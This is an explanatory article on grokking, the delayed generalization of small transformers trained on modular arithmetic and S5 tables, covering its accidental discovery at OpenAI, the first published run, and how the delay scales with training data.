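# The discovery of grokking on small algorithmic datasets

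## Operation tables, memorization and generalization

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks. A network first gets all of its training examples right while failing on examples outside the training set. Much later, after as much as a thousand times more training, it gets the outside examples right too. Researchers at OpenAI found the pattern in 2021 in small networks that were learning tables of arithmetic, and Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named it in *Grokking*. With these tables, the experimenter knows the correct rule exactly, which is almost never possible with photographs or text, and so can say for certain whether a network's answers follow it.

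### Training data, held-out data and two kinds of score

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs the formula on a batch of examples with known answers, measures the error, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each such update is an optimization step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The experimenter keeps some examples, called held-out data, out of training and uses them only to check whether the network has found a general solution (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*).

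For each question, the network outputs a probability for every possible answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer gets the highest probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the questions. Training lowers the loss, but accuracy does not always improve with it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives an example in which the probability on the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question, but some wrong answer always has a slightly higher probability. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8 while accuracy stays at zero.

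Overfitting means doing well on the training data and badly on the held-out data. A common precaution is early stopping, which ends a run once the held-out loss has stopped improving for a set period, which can be short. This rules out a late recovery, but few practitioners expected one. In one experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied a version of the rule to training loss, ending a run after 100 epochs without an improvement of more than 0.0001.

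### A table with blanks

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, much as a clock face keeps only the remainder after division by 12. So 3 + 4 gives 2, and 1 + 4 gives 0. An operation table lists the result for every ordered pair of elements, which here means 25 entries. This one has ten of them missing:

| a + b | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
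| **a = 0** | 0 | | 2 | | 4 |
| **a = 1** | | 2 | 3 | | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | | 4 | 0 | |
| **a = 3** | | 4 | | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | | 1 | | 3 |

The 15 filled cells are the training data, so the training fraction is 60%. The network must fill in the blanks, and validation accuracy is the share it fills correctly.

A lookup table and a general rule can both fit the filled cells perfectly, so their training accuracy is the same. Zhao takes three entries of this table, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table can store all three but gives no answer for 2 + 4, whereas the rule of addition modulo 5 gives 1. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a "distributed lookup table", in which information about particular pairs is spread across a network's weights without a general rule. Memorization here means fitting the training entries without getting held-out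 entries right more often than chance. Grokking means that validation accuracy rises from near chance to near perfect long after training accuracy has become near perfect.

The blanks come from the same table as the filled cells, and a random draw decides which are which. As Zhao points out, the two groups of cells do not differ in the way that daytime and nighttime photographs do. A network that does badly on nighttime photographs may have been trained only on daytime ones, but a network that fits the filled cells and fails on the blanks has not captured the rule.

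### Division and permutations

In division modulo a prime, a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Modulo 5, 1/2 is 3, because 2 × 3 is 6, which leaves remainder 1. Modulo 97, the modulus in most of the original experiments, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98. This works for every b except zero only if the modulus is prime. Modulo 10, for example, 1/4 has no answer, because multiples of 4 are even, and 6/4 has two answers, 4 and 9. Division by zero is undefined for all of these moduli, so the division table has no column for b = 0.

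The entries in the third table are reorderings rather than numbers. The table is for S5, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. (A group is a set with an associative rule for combining its elements, in which one element leaves the others unchanged and every element has an inverse that undoes it.) *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) works through an example. The reordering f moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 5, 3 to 1 and 5 to 3, and leaves 4 where it is. The reordering g moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 5, 4 to 2 and 5 to 4. Doing f and then g takes the object in place 1 to 2 and back to 1. The object in place 2 goes to 5 and then to 4, while the object in place 4 stays there under f and then goes to 2. The objects in places 3 and 5 also end where they began, so the net effect is to swap the objects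 in places 2 and 4.

If g comes first, 4 and 5 change places instead. Order matters in S5, as it does in division but not in addition. Papers differ on which reordering in a written product comes first. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, reads products from right to left. The choice is harmless because it only swaps the table's rows and columns.

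### What the network receives

The input contains none of the structure just described. Power and colleagues gave every element its own arbitrary symbol, or token, and wrote each table entry as a string of five tokens: the first element, a sign for the operation, the second element, an equals sign and the answer. The number 43 is one token, unrelated to the token for 44, so the network has no digits to add. A permutation is also a single token, which doesn't show where each object moves.

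The modulo-5 table shows how much this takes away. Replace 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 by K, R, D, W and M, and put the rows and columns in alphabetical order:

| | D | K | M | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | M | D | | | K |
| **K** | D | K | M | | |
| **M** | R | M | W | | |
| **R** | W | | K | D | |
| **W** | | | D | M | R |

This table has the same 15 entries and ten blanks. Readers can no longer use arithmetic to fill the blanks, but they can still complete the table because no letter occurs twice in any row or column. The column headed M already contains M, W, K and D, so its blank must be R. That leaves W for the other blank in the top row, and readers can fill the remaining blanks in the same way. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle, and a table this small can be solved almost exactly like one.

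The comparison stops being literal in the larger tables. With half the cells of a 97-by-97 addition table blank, the no-repeats rule still leaves about 25 candidates for a typical blank. Filling in such a table correctly takes some grasp of how the elements relate to one another, for instance that the 97 symbols of modular addition form a circle. The only evidence about those relations is how the symbols combine in the training entries, but there is a fair amount of it. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that the held-out pairs in its S5 experiments contain no new elements, only new combinations, and the same holds in practice for the other tables. With half the division table in training, each numerator appears in about 48 training entries.

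### How much data, and what chance looks like

The tables are tiny by the standards of machine learning:

| Operation table | Entries | Possible answers | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 97 × 97 = 9,409 | 97 | 1.03% |
| Division modulo 97 | 97 × 96 = 9,312 | 97 | 1.03% |
| S5 | 120 × 120 = 14,400 | 120 | 0.83% |

Every answer occurs equally often in each full table, so no answer is a better guess than any other. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) used 1,882 entries of the addition table for training and held out the other 7,527. Random guessing would get about 78 of the held-out entries right.

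A network that scores slightly above chance can still have learned something. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce, and the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their product. Jeong and colleagues prove that a network with access to parity alone can get at most one entry in 60 of the full S5 table right. That is double the chance rate, but it would be hard to distinguish from zero on a graph running from 0 to 100%.

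### The standard network and its room to memorize

Power and colleagues used a small transformer throughout, the kind of network behind present-day language models. It turns each token into a list of 128 numbers (the network's width) and passes the lists through 2 layers. In each layer, 4 attention heads move information between positions in the string, and then another block of weights processes each position separately. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the network predicts the answer from the four tokens before it. The researchers calculated loss and accuracy on the answer token only.

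The design has about 400,000 parameters, excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). In the usual layout, a layer of width 128 has 4 × 128² attention weights and 8 × 128² feed-forward weights, so two layers have 393,216. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports about 420,000 parameters in total for a network of the same shape at modulus 97.

That is more than 40 parameters for every entry in the addition table. Parameter counts are only a loose guide to how much a network can store. Song and Ye offer a better one. They trained small transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and found that the networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the original network could store about 314,000 bits. By their accounting, half of the division table modulo 97 contains 4,656 answers at about 6.6 bits each, or about 31,000 bits,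 so the network would have had roughly ten times the capacity it needed to memorize them. This is an extrapolation, because the largest network in their storage measurements had only about 21,000 parameters and its design differed in several details. The training set would still fit if the capacity estimate were five times too high.

Power and colleagues had more direct evidence. They replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, so that the simple rule no longer fitted the data. Their networks still reached 100% training accuracy, at about the same point in training as before.

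So a network of this size can easily memorize the training entries, but that does not mean every run does so before generalizing. Song and Ye also trained networks that they estimated had more than enough capacity to memorize the training entries, and the smaller of these generalized without delay.

Many of the experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. AdamW, the optimizer in most of the original runs, has it built in.

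### Measuring the delay

The delay is the number of optimization steps between near-perfect training accuracy and near-perfect validation accuracy, but papers define "near-perfect" differently. Jeong and colleagues require 100% accuracy on the training entries and 95% on the held-out ones. Song and Ye require 99% and 98%, and they measure the delay in epochs. They train on half of the division table modulo 97 in batches of 512 examples, so an epoch is ten steps. Jeong and colleagues put the whole training set into every batch, so an epoch is one step.

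Delays also vary between runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the split of the table. Over 20 seeds on S5, with 40% of the table in training, Jeong and colleagues found that the step at which validation accuracy reached 95% ranged from 27,600 to 160,500. If the training fraction is low enough, validation accuracy may never reach 95%. The threshold fraction is the training fraction below which no one observes a network generalize, even in the longest practical runs.

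## The accidental discovery and the first published run

According to every published account, OpenAI researchers discovered grokking because someone left a training run going much longer than planned. The accounts differ on who it was, and all of them were written well after the event.

### Whose run it was

The fullest first-hand account comes from Alethea Power, the first of the paper's five authors, who told the story on 14 September 2022 at a networking dinner for women in technology at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The transcript is in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022). Power's team was trying to get neural networks to do mathematics, but the networks commonly reached 100% accuracy on the training data and failed every test on held-out data. A coworker started one such run, went on vacation and forgot to stop it. When he came back a week later, the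 network had learned the task. Power did not name the coworker or specify the task, saying only that it was "addition or division or S5 composition" or whatever else the team had been working on.

Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, from April 2024, quotes the same talk, so it is not independent evidence of the vacation. It gives the task as addition modulo 97, an example Power used later in the talk. It also reports that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team to the network's unexpected accuracy, a detail missing from the transcript.

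A month earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* had given a different account, in which Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of Power's coauthors, wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. They accidentally left some of their experiments running for days rather than hours, and came back to find that the experiments had worked. They teamed up with colleagues to study what had happened only after that. The article quotes neither Burda nor Edwards and gives no source for the story.

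These versions could both be true, since a week is a matter of days and either Burda or Edwards could be the coworker who went on vacation. But Power described one person and one run, while MIT Technology Review describes two people and several experiments, and no published account reconciles them. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports that the team left a model training by accident, but doesn't name anyone. In a forum thread, *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?*, a reader asked whether it was one of the five authors, and which one, or someone else. The only reply was a link to the paper, which does not mention a vacation.

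Both stories are recollections, and nobody has published a log of the accidental run or said how many steps it took. A week would have been long enough for a run like the one the team later published, because a million steps in seven days is fewer than two steps per second, which is slow for such a small network.

The aim that MIT Technology Review describes may also help explain how the team came across the effect. Finding the smallest sufficient number of examples requires training some networks on barely enough of them, and Power and colleagues later found that long delays are typical under those conditions.

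### From workshop paper to preprint

The paper first appeared on 7 May 2021 at the Math-AI workshop, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, part of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Submissions closed on 26 February, according to the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021). Late generalization is the paper's main subject, so the team had very probably seen it by then.

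The earliest possible date is harder to establish. In the talk, Power said the team released the paper about a year after Power joined. If Power meant the workshop version and was already on the team when the accident happened, the accident took place between about mid-2020 and February 2021. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review wrote that it happened "two years ago", which is a year too late. The writer may have counted from the better-known version of the paper, which the team posted on the preprint server arXiv on 6 January 2022.

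Outsiders were already discussing the result in spring 2021. On 30 May a blogger, dmm (2021), linked to the workshop paper in *"double descent" and "grokking"*, calling the left-hand graph in its first figure "quite striking" and the fourth figure remarkable. In the January 2022 preprint, the graphs in those positions show the accuracy and loss curves of a single run on modular division. Unless the team rearranged its figures, that run had been public for about seven months before the preprint.

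The preprint also looks like an extended version of the workshop paper. The workshop allowed four pages of main text with unlimited appendices, and the preprint's main text is still only about four pages. Its discussion seems to have been written before one of the appendices. In the discussion, the researchers say they plan to test whether measures of flatness (how little the loss changes when the weights are disturbed) correlate with generalization, but the appendix already reports a first test of this.

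The author order changed between the two versions. The Math-AI workshop's *Accepted Papers* lists Edwards first, followed by Power, Burda, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra. The preprint lists Power first, then Burda, then Edwards, and gives Misra's affiliation as Google, with a note that he was at OpenAI at the time of the work. The change is weak evidence about the discovery, because the order in a workshop's list may only reflect who filled in the submission form.

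### The name

"Grok" is a Martian word in Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In the passage that Power read out, it means "to understand so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the observed". Power argued that the word suited the networks because the team had looked inside one that had learned modular addition and found that it had arranged the numbers in a circle.

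This argument is about what the network ends up with, and it would apply equally to a network that generalized straight away. The paper defines grokking only by the timing of the two accuracy curves, so a network can meet the definition whether or not anyone would say it understands division.

Readers could easily take "grokking" in the other sense. Three weeks after the workshop, the blogger dmm explained it as finding the exact solution to a problem from a small amount of data that describes it precisely, without mentioning the delay.

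Power and colleagues distinguished their finding from a similar-looking earlier result. In 2015, Neelakantan and colleagues had published what the OpenAI team calls a "grok-like" learning curve on an algorithmic task. The difficulty in that work was optimization, or getting training to make progress, whereas the OpenAI networks had no trouble fitting the training data.

### Half of the division table

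The first run shown in the preprint is on division modulo 97. The researchers trained the network on 50% of the entries (4,656) and held out the other 4,656.

They trained it with Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. A gradient gives the direction and steepness of the change in the loss. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the size of a step depends much less on the size of the gradient than in plain gradient descent. In the settings that Power and colleagues list for most of their experiments, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last 50. The learning rate, which scales every step, rises to 0.001 over the first ten steps and then stays there.

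The researchers report two changes to their usual settings for this run. They turned off weight decay, which usually makes generalization begin sooner, and said they did so to emphasize how late it can begin. They also raised the training limit from 100,000 steps to a million. This was just as important to the result, because at the usual limit the run would have ended at about the point where validation accuracy started to rise, and it would have been recorded as a failure to generalize.

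Each step used a batch of 512 equations. Since 4,656 divided by 512 is about 9.1, an epoch took about nine steps, or ten if the last 48 equations formed a smaller batch. The table below uses 9.1 steps per epoch and rounds the milestones to powers of ten, as the researchers do. The last column assumes a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

| Stage of the run | Steps | Epochs completed by the end | Share of all steps | Share of a logarithmic axis |
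|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy climbs to near perfect | 1 to 1,000 | 110 | 0.1% | one half |
| Validation accuracy stays near chance | 1,000 to 100,000 | 11,000 | 9.9% | one third |
| Validation accuracy climbs to near perfect | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 90% | one sixth |

The network had trained on each training equation about 11,000 times before it generalized more than slightly, and about 110,000 times by the end of the run.

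Power and colleagues report that training accuracy became near-perfect in "less than" 1,000 steps and validation accuracy in "close to" a million. These figures are approximate, and they don't define near-perfect for this graph, though they used a threshold of 99% in a separate experiment on S5. The delay is most of a million steps by any reasonable threshold.

Power and colleagues write that validation accuracy starts to rise above chance only after 1,000 times more steps than the network needed to get close to perfect on the training data. This factor is the best-known number in the paper, but it barely fits their own milestones. They report near-perfect training accuracy in less than 1,000 steps, and a rise in validation accuracy that starts at about 100,000 steps and ends at about a million. For the rise to start after 1,000 times as many steps, training accuracy would have to be close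 to perfect by step 100, after only 11 epochs. The factor fits the end of the rise much better, since a million is 1,000 times 1,000. If training accuracy was near perfect only shortly before step 1,000, the rise began after about 100 times as many steps.

### Why the loss rose while accuracy stood still

Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began what Power and colleagues call a second descent. They saw no such reversal in accuracy. According to Power's talk, the accidental run followed the same pattern. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed at zero while the loss kept rising, and then both recovered.

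The loss can rise without any change in accuracy, which depends only on the network's top answer. Suppose there are 97 possible answers, and the network gives the right one a probability of 1/97 and its top answer, which is wrong, slightly more. The loss on that question is 4.6, the natural logarithm of 97. If the network later gives the same wrong answer a probability close to 1 and the right one a probability of one in a million, the loss rises to 13.8. Accuracy does not change, because the top answer is still wrong.

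Training can easily produce this sort of misplaced confidence. Once a network gets every training equation right, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more certain. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of about 0.1, while 0.999 gives about 0.001. One way to become more certain is to make all of its outputs more extreme, but this also makes the network more confident in its answers to held-out equations, nearly all of which are wrong at this stage. This is the standard explanation for such a rise, but Power and colleagues don't report how confident the network was in this run.

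The same arithmetic explains how the network could keep changing long after it had fitted the training data. Without weight decay, only the training loss moved the weights. That loss is not zero even at perfect accuracy, so each batch still produced a gradient. Because Adam rescales the gradients, small ones do not necessarily lead to small steps.

Validation loss can also stay high after accuracy has begun to recover. For example, a network might answer half of the held-out equations correctly with near certainty, but assign the right answer a probability of one in a million on each of the rest. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its average loss would be 6.9, higher than the 4.6 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 97 answers.

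Accuracy could hardly have fallen in the first 100,000 steps, because the network was already scoring at around the level of random guessing, which gets about 48 of the 4,656 held-out equations right. Only the loss could show that its answers were getting worse. Early stopping based on that loss would almost certainly have ended the run long before the recovery.

### How sudden the rise was

Power and colleagues write that validation accuracy "suddenly begins" to increase, and MIT Technology Review compares the change to a lightbulb switching on. The change looks sudden on the graph partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps takes up the same width, so the 900,000 steps from 100,000 to a million are drawn as wide as the nine steps from 1 to 10.

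On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, the network would fit the training data within the first tenth of a millimetre. Validation accuracy would stay near chance for about another centimetre, then climb over the remaining nine. The climb may therefore have taken about nine times as many steps as the wait before it.

The published milestones give only the start and end of the rise in accuracy, which may have been steep for part of those 900,000 steps and slow for the rest. The logarithmic axis was a reasonable choice, since the first stage would be invisible on a linear one. But the abrupt curve in this graph is not evidence that something abrupt happened inside the network.

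### What one run can establish

One run is enough to show that grokking can happen. The network could not have got nearly all of the 4,656 held-out equations right by luck, since each had 97 possible answers. Held-out equations leaking into the training set would not explain the curve either. The network fitted its training equations in under 1,000 steps, so it would presumably have learned leaked ones about as quickly, and validation accuracy would have risen early.

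A graph cannot easily rule out a subtler programming error. Power added in the talk that the team had recreated the effect many times and had written two completely independent implementations, which behaved the same way. That makes a bug unlikely, although Power gave no counts and both implementations came from the same team. Quanta Magazine reports that the team also checked the result with different networks. If so, little of that work is in the paper, whose experiments all use a transformer of the same size, with variations such as added noise or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

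The run also shows that a network can grok without weight decay, since none was used. Identifying what caused the late rise would require comparing runs that differ in only one respect, and this is a single run.

The graph also gives little indication of how often a run like this one succeeds or how much the delay varies. Power and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with three seeds, but they give no range of delays for division at this training fraction without weight decay. Validation accuracy finished climbing close to the limit of a million steps, so a somewhat slower seed would have reached the limit first.

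In the published run, the network was tested on the missing cells of the same division table it was trained on, so it never had to use a different modulus or handle a number that was absent from its training data. Some press coverage overstates the result. Quanta Magazine writes that the network could "suddenly ace any test data", and Communications of the ACM says it could predict patterns in "all types of test data".

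Power and colleagues call the run a "dramatic example" of late generalization in the graph's caption and a "typical example" in the main text. The two descriptions are compatible because they call the run typical only for training sets close to the smallest from which the network generalized within the step limit. They saw this pattern on all the operations they studied. With larger training sets, they report, the training and validation curves track each other more closely.

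## How the delay grows as the training fraction shrinks

In the preprint's division run, the network trained on half of the table. Power and colleagues also used S5 to measure how the time to generalize depends on the amount of training data. Near the lower end of the range they describe, removing a sixth of the training equations made the networks take five to eight times as long to generalize.

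### The S5 learning-time curve

At each training fraction, the researchers trained networks with seven different seeds and noted when validation accuracy first reached 99%. They raised the step limit from their usual 100,000 to 500,000 to capture more of the increase in training time. Between training fractions of roughly 25% and 30%, removing each percentage point of data lengthened the median time to reach 99% by 40–50%.

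One percentage point of the S5 table is 144 equations. From 30% (4,320 equations) down to 25% (3,600), the increases of 40% to 50% per point compound to a factor of between 5.4 (1.4⁵) and 7.6 (1.5⁵). The factor is slightly larger in epochs because a smaller training set takes fewer batches to get through, so the networks at 25% made roughly six to nine times as many passes through their data as the networks at 30%.

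All of this growth was in the delay after the network fit the training equations. Training accuracy reached 99% after 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and it tended to get there sooner when there was less data.

A median suits an experiment with a step limit. The median of seven runs is the fourth fastest, so the researchers could calculate it even if three runs hit the limit. An average over the finished runs would be too low because it would leave out the slowest ones. Seven seeds still give only a rough estimate, since Jeong and colleagues found an almost sixfold spread between seeds on S5.

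Power and colleagues report a similar increase on every table their networks could complete, but they give a growth rate only for S5.

### A cost in time instead of accuracy

On S5, final validation accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions, and only the number of steps needed to reach it changed. Usually, less training data lowers a network's final accuracy. A classifier of animal photographs that loses half of its examples, for instance, can still fit the rest perfectly but does worse on new photographs.

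The task itself probably explains much of this. The S5 table contains no noise, and a single rule determines every entry. A network that learns the rule from 3,600 equations can fill in the missing entries as well as one that learns it from 4,320. Photographs follow no such rule, and each one may carry information that the others lack.

Power and colleagues describe the effect as a way to trade computation for data, and they suggest looking for it on other datasets. Even on these tables, more computation cannot always make up for less data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) predicted that training sets close to a critical size would produce what they call semi-grokking, in which accuracy rises late but stops well short of 100%, and they then demonstrated it.

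### Exponential, power law or threshold

Power and colleagues call the increase exponential. Strictly, this means that each percentage point removed from the training fraction multiplies the time by the same factor, however little data is left, so the time becomes very long but is always finite. A power law, in which the time is proportional to a fixed negative power of the training fraction, also gives a finite time for any fraction above zero. If there is a true threshold, however, the time grows without limit as the training fraction approaches it, and below it no amount of training is enough.

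The table below compares one curve of each kind, with the time at 30% set to 1. All three roughly match the S5 figures at 25%. The 24% threshold is illustrative, and nobody has measured it.

| Training fraction | Exponential: 45% longer per point | Power law: fraction to the power −10 | Threshold: 1 / (fraction − 24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 26% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3 |
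| 25% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 20% | 41 | 58 | never |
| 15% | 260 | 1,000 | never |

Between 25% and 30%, the exponential and the power law are almost the same curve. On the power law, removing the first percentage point of training data increases the time to generalize by 40%, and removing the last increases it by 48%, which fits the published range of 40–50% as well as an exponential does. The threshold curve fits less well, because removing the first point adds only 20% and removing the last doubles the time. If the 40–50% increase holds for every point, this threshold curve is wrong, although one with a much lower threshold, such as 6%, could still fit. But the published range is a loose summary of medians over seven seeds, so it cannot exclude a nearby threshold.

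Neither the exponential nor the power law can hold at training fractions far above 30%. The median time at 25% was at most 500,000 steps. If each added percentage point divided that time by 1.4, it would fall to about 110 steps at 50%, and the power law gives about 490. Both are below the 1,000 or more steps that the networks needed to fit their training equations, so the curve has to flatten as data increases. A threshold would flatten the curve, but it would also flatten if there were no threshold, because a network is unlikely to master the held-out equations before it has learned the training equations.

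### Evidence for a threshold fraction

A small model shows why a threshold might exist. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues studied addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which can be paired in 55 ways if order is ignored. Their network gives each number a position, adds the two positions and decodes the total. If the training set contains both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, an ideal network learns positions that give the same total for both, since both answers are 5. Each such pair of sums adds an equation that the positions must satisfy. When there are too few equations, other arrangements fit the training data as well as even spacing along a line does. Once there are enough, even spacing is the only solution, and the network can then work out sums it has never seen.

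Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of the training data forcing an even spacing rises steeply at a training fraction of about 40%. In their theory, the time to reach that spacing is proportional to 1/λ₃, where λ₃ measures how strongly the equations correct the slowest-moving error in the positions. λ₃ shrinks as data is removed and is usually zero below the threshold. When it is zero, the time is infinite because the training data does not determine the answer. Trained networks showed a similar change near 40%, but the researchers stopped training after 10,000 steps. The theory also covers only networks that add positions, and S5 is a harder task.

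In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found a critical training fraction for a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic, both with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, but could not determine its exact value because runs close to it took so long. AdamW seemed to need less data, though Gromov could not rule out that plain gradient descent would work with a training fraction of around 20% after an extremely long time. The critical fraction fell as the modulus grew, and Gromov expects that choosing the training entries carefully would lower it further.

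Experiments with transformers on modular addition show a similar pattern:

- Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), used modulus 113. Their networks generalized immediately with 60% or more of the table and late with 30–50%. With 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.
- Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, used modulus 97. At 30% the network fitted its training data in about 200 steps and reached 100% validation accuracy after 9,100. At 15% validation accuracy was still close to zero after 25,000 epochs.
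- In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), the time to generalize fell from about 3,500 steps at the smallest sufficient training set to about 500 with more data. The time to memorize barely changed.

In these results, the practical limit for addition is somewhere between 20% and 30% in the first set-up and between 15% and 30% in the second. The limit depends on more than the table. When Hu and colleagues ran OpenAI's own code on addition modulo 97, validation accuracy only began to rise at a training fraction of around 40%. They got the lower figure with a simpler input format and, apparently, a smaller network.

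The most systematic test uses a method from physics. A sharp transition looks blurred in a small system, but it should become sharper and stay in the same place as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, treated the modulus as the size of the system. They trained transformers on addition for 13 primes from 53 to 251, at ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination and a limit of 40,000 steps. They measured how concentrated the network's internal activity on held-out entries was in five directions, because earlier work had linked generalization to activity becoming more organized.

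The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper with larger primes. The curves of a statistic comparing the seeds, one for each prime, crossed at a training fraction of about 39%. In a finer sweep with primes up to 397, they crossed at about 42%. The variation between seeds also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with the prime, whereas in a gradual change it should level off. Bi and colleagues conclude that the data strongly disfavor a gradual change, but they could not establish what type of transition it is. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, also found a sharp boundary by measuring the share of seeds that generalized.

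This is good evidence that a boundary exists for a given training recipe, but weaker evidence that networks below the boundary would never generalize, because all the runs had the same step limit. The larger tables also got less training per entry within that limit. With batches of 512 and a training fraction of 40%, 40,000 steps are about 2,300 epochs at modulus 149 but about 325 at modulus 397.

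Gromov observed that the threshold falls as the table grows, and the difference in epochs could hide the same effect here. The theoretical analysis in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) also suggests a falling threshold. The paper includes an experiment on training sets of 2p^(5/3) entries, where p is the modulus. The full table has p² entries, so these sets cover 44% of the table at modulus 97 but only 27% at modulus 397.

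### Slowness near a critical point

In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) propose that closeness to a threshold is the general cause of grokking. They studied a linear classifier, a much simpler system in which they could prove what happens after unlimited training.

In the simplest version of their problem, the training data consists of N random points in d dimensions, all with the same label. The right solution is to give every point that label, which the classifier can do by making its constant term dominate. But there may be a direction in which all the training points lie on the same side of the origin. A classifier that fits the training data using this direction will get some new points wrong. For large problems, such a direction almost certainly exists if there are fewer than two training points per dimension (d/N above 1/2), and the classifier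 then never generalizes perfectly. If there are more than two, the direction almost certainly does not exist, and the classifier eventually generalizes perfectly.

Just on the right side of this boundary, no direction separates all the points from the origin, but some almost do. Training can follow one of these directions for a very long time before the constant term takes over. Physicists call this critical slowing down. The delay grows without limit as d/N approaches 1/2, provided the points are also widely scattered.

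The delay can grow at very different rates near a critical point, depending on the model. In a version of the model with only two data points, Beck and colleagues find that the ratio of generalization time to training time grows as exp(½ ln² x), where x is 1 − 2d/N, the distance from the critical point. Reducing x from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 2,800, and as x approaches zero the ratio grows faster than any power law. In an earlier model of linear regression, the same three researchers had found that the delay grows only logarithmically. The S5 curve could therefore be gentle or extremely steep near a threshold and still be an example of critical slowing down.

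Beck and colleagues read the S5 curve as showing that networks generalize perfectly if and only if the training fraction exceeds a critical value. That goes beyond the measurements, which show the time to generalize rising steeply, up to a limit of 500,000 steps. They present the general claim only as a conjecture and leave finite tables like those of Power and colleagues to future work.

### A power law from 297 runs

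Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to a much broader sweep, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The networks were not transformers but plain feed-forward networks with two hidden layers. For each of the two tables, Kataria tried every combination of these settings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| H | width of the network | 128, 256, 512 |
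| D | training fraction | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.97 |
| η | learning rate | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 |
| λ | strength of weight decay | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 |

That makes 384 configurations, each run with one seed for up to 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 of them, and another 59 never reached 95% validation accuracy. For the remaining 297, the best-fitting power law for T, the number of steps to 95%, was

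T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

D is the training fraction, which Kataria calls "data complexity" in places. Doubling it cuts the time to about a quarter. The exponent was similar for the two tables, at −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division.

This dependence is far weaker than the one for S5. With an exponent of −2.04, going from 30% to 25% of the table would lengthen training by 45%, whereas on S5 removing a single percentage point lengthened it by about that much. Expressed as a power law, the S5 figures over the same range give an exponent between −9 and −11.

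Nearness to a threshold could explain the gap. The illustrative threshold curve in the earlier table has an average exponent of −9.8 between 25% and 30%, but only −2.1 between 30% and 97%, so one curve can produce both numbers depending on where it is measured. Kataria's sweep includes only one training fraction where such a curve is steep, and the next is 50%. Many of the runs with more data hardly grokked. One configuration trained on 70% of the addition table generalized in only 300 steps.

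The two experiments also use different operations and types of network, so the comparison cannot establish that a threshold is responsible. The 59 runs that did not finish were slower than the limit, and if most of them had 30% of the table, leaving them out made the exponent too small in magnitude. There is slight evidence of this, since ten more runs dropped out and the exponent shrank to −1.88 when Kataria required 99% accuracy instead of 95%. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which can include unfinished runs, but reports only that its coefficients have the same signs.

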